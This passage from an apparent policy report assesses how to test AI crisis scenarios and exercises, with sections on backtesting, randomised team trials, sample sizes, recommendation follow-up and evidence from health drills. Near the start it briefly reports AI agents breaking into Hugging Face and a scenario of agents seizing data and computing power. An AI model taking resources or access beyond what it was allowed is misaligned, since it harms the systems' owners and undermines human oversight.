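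| Nvidia loses almost $600 billion in a day, January 2025 | An "AI bust" in 2025 | 1 | 3 |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | Open-source agents hijack data and computing power in the late 2020s | 2 | 3 |
| AI apparently solves a Millennium Prize problem, September 2026 | AI brings discoveries in medicine and energy | 1 | 2 |

DeepSeek's release is the clearest success. In AI "Wild West", AI products from authoritarian states attract some British users in 2025 because they are advanced and competitively priced, while many others remain wary. However, the Government Office for Science updated its web version of the set in April 2025, three months after R1. A scorer would need an earlier copy to confirm that the passage dates from January 2024.

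The Nvidia crash shows how easily a reader can give a scenario too much credit for anticipating an event. The scenario has the right year and a sudden loss of confidence among investors. But its investors leave because companies delay AI systems that make too many errors, whereas Nvidia's investors worried that a good system had cost so little to build. A pension fund that prepared for the scenario would have watched for disappointing products and missed the Nvidia crash.

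The Hugging Face case is harder to judge. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, agents take resources they have no right to because they put their goals ahead of any damage they cause, which is quite close to what happened. But in the scenario, these agents come from open-source developers, and big companies' safety measures have kept pace with their mainstream tools. A security official who took the scenario literally would have wrongly focused on open-source developers.

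The strict scores total 8 out of 15 and the generous scores total 14. That gap is probably larger than the difference between a good scenario set and a mediocre one, so the scorers would need worked examples for every level before they started.

Vague scenarios will score too well even with careful scorers, because a phrase like "AI causes serious disruption" matches almost any bad news. A set of scenarios that covers both extremes of every uncertainty will also contain something close to most outcomes. A long list of specific events offers many chances for at least one to come true by luck. If each of the fifteen turning points had an independent 20 per cent chance of coming true, at least one would do so 96 per cent of the time.

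Mengesha and colleagues compared their library of AI crises with the five worlds in the 2026 British set and judged that every crisis could happen in at least two of them. This suited their purpose, since it meant that the crises fell within the government's own view of the future. But it's a reason for caution in a backtest, because finding a world that fits the latest crisis proves very little if any crisis would fit at least two of the five.

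One remedy is to mix the real events with decoys, plausible events that didn't happen. Suppose 80 per cent of the real events score at least 2, but so do 70 per cent of the decoys. The set of scenarios then has an advantage of only 10 percentage points over chance matches. A set vague enough to match all the real events and all the decoys would have no advantage. Scorers will recognise famous events, so the descriptions should omit names, and the best decoys would be events that nearly happened.

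A backtest could also show when to retire a scenario. In AI Disappoints, AI systems still struggle with complex reasoning in 2030. Models had clearly passed that limit by 2026, so a department still planning for 2030 with this scenario would be testing itself against a future that was no longer possible. The department could keep the scenario's market crash but assume today's level of AI.

The main weakness of backtesting is that there is only one history. A break that had a 5 per cent chance probably didn't happen, but writers may still have been right to include it. The numbers are also small. Suppose the scenarios cover four of the ten breaks on the list and 14 of the 20 gradual developments. Coverage is then 40 per cent for breaks and 70 per cent for gradual developments, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 66 points in favour of gradual developments to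 6 points in favour of breaks. Researchers would need to backtest several sets of scenarios, and all of them would still be tested against the same few breaks.

### Give teams a surprise they haven't rehearsed

The count and the backtest concern what scenarios contain. Researchers would have to run an experiment to find out whether adding breaks helps people respond.

Researchers would recruit teams of six, preferably officials, and randomly assign each team to rehearse either a standard set of scenarios or a set of equal length that includes sudden breaks. Some time later, every team would face the same simulated crisis, built around a break that neither group had rehearsed. If one group had rehearsed a chip blockade and a market crash, for example, the final crisis might be a sudden loss of access to American AI models. The final crisis should be written by people who haven't seen either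 set of training materials, so that they can't accidentally favour one group.

Judges who don't know which group a team belongs to would score its time to notice the break, the quality of its decisions and its recovery time. Time to notice runs from the first sign of the break until the team writes down that its plan no longer fits. Experts would set the criteria for decision quality beforehand. Recovery time is how long the team takes to restore, say, 80 per cent of a lost service. Someone would have to remove remarks such as "this is like the blockade we did last month" from the transcripts, because the judges could tell from them which training the team had received.

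The researchers should choose one main outcome in advance. If they test three independent outcomes at the usual 5 per cent level, they have a 14 per cent chance of finding at least one apparent benefit when there is none.

#### How many teams?

Suppose teams take 40 minutes on average to notice a break, with a standard deviation of 20 minutes. An improvement of half a standard deviation would save ten minutes. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, each group needs about

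2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d²*

teams. With *d* = 0.5, the formula gives 63, and a small correction raises it to 64. Two groups of 64 teams, with six people in each, come to 768 people. The team is the unit that counts, because six people in one room hear the same arguments and reach one decision. Analysing them as 768 independent results would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

Rehearsing breaks would have helped if the teams that did it noticed the new break sooner without raising more false alarms. To check for false alarms, each team should also play a quiet episode in which its original plan still works. If both groups were equally fast on average, the 95 per cent interval for the difference would extend about a third of a standard deviation either side of zero, which would rule out the ten-minute benefit but not a five-minute one.

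Experiments with pilots suggest that unpredictable and varied training can prepare them for surprises. *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues, 2018) describes a study in a flight simulator. According to Inside Science, the researchers told one group about the control problems they would face and left the other to work them out as they happened. The second group, whose training was also more varied, did better in a surprise test.

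The benefit may have come from the uncertainty rather than from any particular problem. If so, an exercise in which everyone knows that an AI take-off is coming would give players little practice at noticing one. A third group could test this by rehearsing the standard scenarios without being told their order or timing. Training is also much easier in flying than in government, because a pilot finds out within seconds whether a correction has worked, while a minister may wait months.

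Research on teams shows that experiments of this type are feasible. *Training adaptive teams* compared three training methods in 26 teams that flew nine simulated drone missions, three of which were critical tests. One method, perturbation training, restricted how team members could interact so that they had to find new ways to coordinate. *Guided Reflexivity and the Importance of Strategy Change to Adaptive Team Performance* had 97 teams of three play a command-and-control video game with three routine missions and two that made new kinds of demands. Georganta found that teams with earlier experience of adapting made decisions faster on a novel task.

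Such studies are often too small to detect a moderate benefit. If 26 teams were divided evenly between three methods, each group would have about nine. A comparison of two groups that size could reliably detect only differences of at least about 1.4 standard deviations, or 28 minutes in the example.

#### Cheaper designs

Researchers can reduce the cost in several ways:

| Design | Teams per group | People in total |
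|---|---|---|
| Six people per team, detects half a standard deviation | 64 | 768 |
| Three people per team | 64 | 384 |
| Six per team, with an earlier test as a baseline | 41 | 492 |
| Three per team, with an earlier test | 41 | 246 |
| Six per team, detects only 0.8 of a standard deviation | 26 | 312 |

The rows with an earlier test are based on a correlation of 0.6 between a team's two scores, which lets researchers adjust for some teams being better from the start. But the earlier test might teach both groups to expect surprises and so shrink the difference between them. Smaller teams avoid that problem, though a group of three can't represent many departments. The last design is the most tempting but the least useful, because researchers would usually fail to detect a real ten-minute improvement.

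Adding the experiment to exercises that will happen anyway may be cheapest. RAND says it has run hundreds of AI crisis simulations, more than the 128 sessions this trial needs. Such a programme would have to add random assignment, a common final test and judges who don't know the group assignments. The organisers would also need several versions of the final crisis, since officials talk to each other and a single surprise wouldn't stay secret for long.

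This trial would show only whether including sudden breaks improves an exercise. To test whether exercises are worth holding, researchers would need another 64 teams that read a briefing instead. With six people per team, that would raise the total to 1,152 participants.

Even in the largest version, the main weakness would be that a simulated crisis lasts a few hours and nobody loses a job over it, so teams may take risks that real officials wouldn't. Researchers could repeat the final test after six months to see whether the effects of training last, but they still couldn't tell from a simulation whether a cabinet would act in a real crisis.

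#### Could AI players stand in for people?

AI players would make the trial far cheaper, since a researcher could run a thousand sessions overnight. They would also be useful for preparing it, because AI teams could reveal that a crisis has an obvious solution, that the clues arrive too late, or that two rules contradict each other. An AI facilitator could treat every human team the same way, which would remove some of the random variation between sessions.

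Language models have serious problems as replacements for human players. Their training data may include published scenarios and accounts of past exercises, so nobody could be sure that the final surprise was new to them. They also don't worry about embarrassing a superior or about press coverage. If exercises fail mainly because officials don't act on what they know, a player without those worries leaves out what researchers need to study.

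A thousand runs of one model also provide much less evidence about players in general than a thousand different players would. If half of the variation in scores came from differences between models and half from chance within each run, the thousand runs would provide about as much evidence as two independent players. Using many different models would help, but companies train them on much of the same text.

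Before relying on AI players, researchers could run a small trial with people and repeat it with AI players to see whether the training has the same effect on both. Mengesha and colleagues took a similar first step with a simpler task, using language models to rate written assessments of government capabilities before a planned survey of experts. It is much easier to check a model's ratings of a text against human work than its handling of a crisis. Researchers should also separately test human teams with AI assistance, because officials will probably use it in a real emergency.

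### Check what changed a year later

The fourth test would look for failure to act on an exercise's recommendations. Before the exercise, an independent reviewer would record the organisation's relevant plans, budgets and legal powers. Afterwards, each recommendation would get a named owner, a deadline and a description of the evidence needed to show it was complete. The reviewer would return after six, 12 and 24 months and accept only that evidence, such as a signed contract for a backup supplier or a new power to disconnect a dangerous system.

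Researchers could measure the share of an exercise's recommendations that an organisation has carried out, and compare it with changes of the same kind in similar organisations that haven't yet had the exercise. A government that plans to train every organisation eventually could choose the order at random, which would make the comparison fair. If the organisations that went first had made clearly more of these changes, that would be evidence that the exercise helps.

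The reviewer should also compare completion rates for recommendations about breaks and for ordinary ones. If officials complete 60 per cent of the ordinary recommendations and 20 per cent of those about breaks, they are neglecting breaks. If they complete 20 per cent of both, the problem is poor follow-up in general, and bolder scenarios wouldn't solve it.

#### What health-emergency drills show

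Health agencies have run such exercises for decades and still know little about the results. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) identifies 15 studies with useful lessons on how to run them. Ten described a single exercise, and only two gave enough detail to meet every item on the reviewers' quality checklist. The review describes research on how exercises affect real emergencies as underdeveloped.

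Most evaluations rely on participants' opinions. In *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic*, more than 85 per cent of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that they were better prepared after a tabletop exercise. They may be right, but people who have just spent a day on an exercise have reason to think it was worthwhile. In *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, participants rated the exercises lowest on identifying key gaps. People can evidently enjoy an exercise and feel readier without learning much about what would go wrong.

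The European record on follow-up is poor. Utheim and colleagues examined 17 simulation exercises and two reviews of real responses that the European Commission organised between 2005 and 2018. The 19 reports contained 357 recommendations. Only six reports listed who should follow up each recommendation, and none included an action plan. The teams that ran the exercises had no authority to make anyone act, and some recommendations were too vague to check.

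Several problems came up repeatedly. A 2005 exercise led to a recommendation for a system to share data in real time during a crisis, and similar advice followed in 2009, 2013, 2017 and 2018. In 2021 the Commission listed ten early lessons from Covid-19, and Utheim and colleagues found earlier recommendations that matched eight of them. This strongly suggests that the exercises had exposed real weaknesses that nobody fixed.

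The figure of eight out of ten probably overstates how well the exercises did, because vague advice, like a vague scenario in a backtest, matches many outcomes. One of the ten lessons is that "preparedness needs constant investment, scrutiny and review", which would match advice from almost any exercise. With 357 recommendations to choose from, a few matches would appear by chance. The repeated advice about sharing data is better evidence, because it is specific and the need for it persisted for 13 years.

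Missing reports are another problem. The WHO supported 117 exercises from 2016 to 2019, but Copper and colleagues could obtain reports on only 56. Suppose a follow-up found that 22 of those 56, or 39 per cent, had led to a real change. The share for all 117 could then be anywhere from 19 to 71 per cent, depending on how many of the other 61 had also led to one. An AI exercise programme should therefore list every exercise before it takes place, so that disappointing ones can't be left out without anyone noticing.

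*From Preparedness to Documented Operational Readiness* maps public evidence from European countries. Of its 21 observations about exercises and learning, 13 concerned an established mechanism, seven concerned a completed exercise, and only one contained evidence from a real event.

#### Two exercises before the Manchester Arena bombing

The Manchester Arena bombing is a rare case of a real emergency that happened soon after a similar exercise. On 22 May 2017, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the arena, and 116 others needed medical treatment. Two months earlier, local health services had held two exercises to test a new plan for distributing casualties between hospitals. The first, Exercise Elsa, was a one-day tabletop exercise with 108 participants and about 400 imaginary casualties. The second, Exercise Socrates, simulated a suicide bombing and gun attack at Manchester airport in real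 time.

Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed staff who had responded to terrorist attacks in 2017. They received 86 replies, 79 of them about the Manchester bombing, and interviewed 21 people. Staff who had taken part in an exercise felt better prepared than those who hadn't. They described following the plan they had recently practised, feeling confident in their roles and helping colleagues who had missed the exercises. Many also thought it mattered that the practice was so recent.

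This evidence is mostly people's own opinions, although Skryabina and colleagues call it "strong objective evidence" that exercises improved the response. Nobody randomly assigned staff to the exercises, and Elsa's participants were mainly commanders, who may have been better prepared anyway. Hospital records of how quickly each patient received treatment would be more objective, but would still need a comparison.

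Even so, it is some of the most direct evidence available, and the detailed accounts of people using the new plan are believable. They support rehearsing a specific plan shortly before a similar event, but are much weaker evidence that an AI exercise will help with an unfamiliar break several years later.

#### Changes on paper

The main weakness of tracking is that a change isn't always an improvement. If reviewers count completed recommendations, officials will have a reason to propose easy ones. An organisation could rewrite a plan, create a committee and respond no faster than before. Reviewers can reduce this problem by rating the importance of each recommendation before work on it starts, and by testing a sample of the changes. For example, if a ministry says it can now run a service without AI, reviewers could ask it to do so for an afternoon.

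The comparison also needs many organisations. Suppose 20 per cent would make an important change without an exercise and 40 per cent would do so after one. Researchers would need about 82 organisations in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. No national government has that many ministries, but a trial could include councils, hospitals and companies that run essential services. For security agencies, a reviewer with the right clearance could publish the number of completed changes without revealing what they were.

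### Waiting for a real break would take too long

It might seem simpler to wait for a real break and see who copes. If a break has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, the chance that it won't happen in ten years is

0.98¹⁰ = 0.82, or 82 per cent.

The chance of seeing even one sudden break would pass 50 per cent only after 35 years. By then the AI systems, the officials and the exercises would all have changed. If no break came, nobody could tell whether the preparation had been good, bad or unnecessary.

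Health agencies have long faced this problem. The United States spent well over $20 billion on health security in the years after 2002, according to *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises*. Yet there was little systematic data for comparing programmes, partly because large emergencies are too rare for most statistical methods.

Studying several kinds of break helps only a little. With five independent kinds, each with a 2 per cent yearly chance, the probability of at least one break in ten years is 64 per cent. But a single event would show only how people cope with that kind of break, and organisations that did well might simply have been better run. The event would be much more informative if organisations were trained in a random order, because researchers could compare those that had done the exercise with those that had not if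 a break occurred when half had done it.

Short drills can produce data far more often than real breaks do. The National Health Service in England requires hospitals to hold a communication exercise at least every six months. In a simple AI version, someone would call a department without warning, describe a sudden loss of AI services, and time how long it took to reach a person with the authority to act. The result wouldn't show whether that person made a good decision, but a drop from nine hours in March to 40 minutes in September would be an improvement anyone could check.
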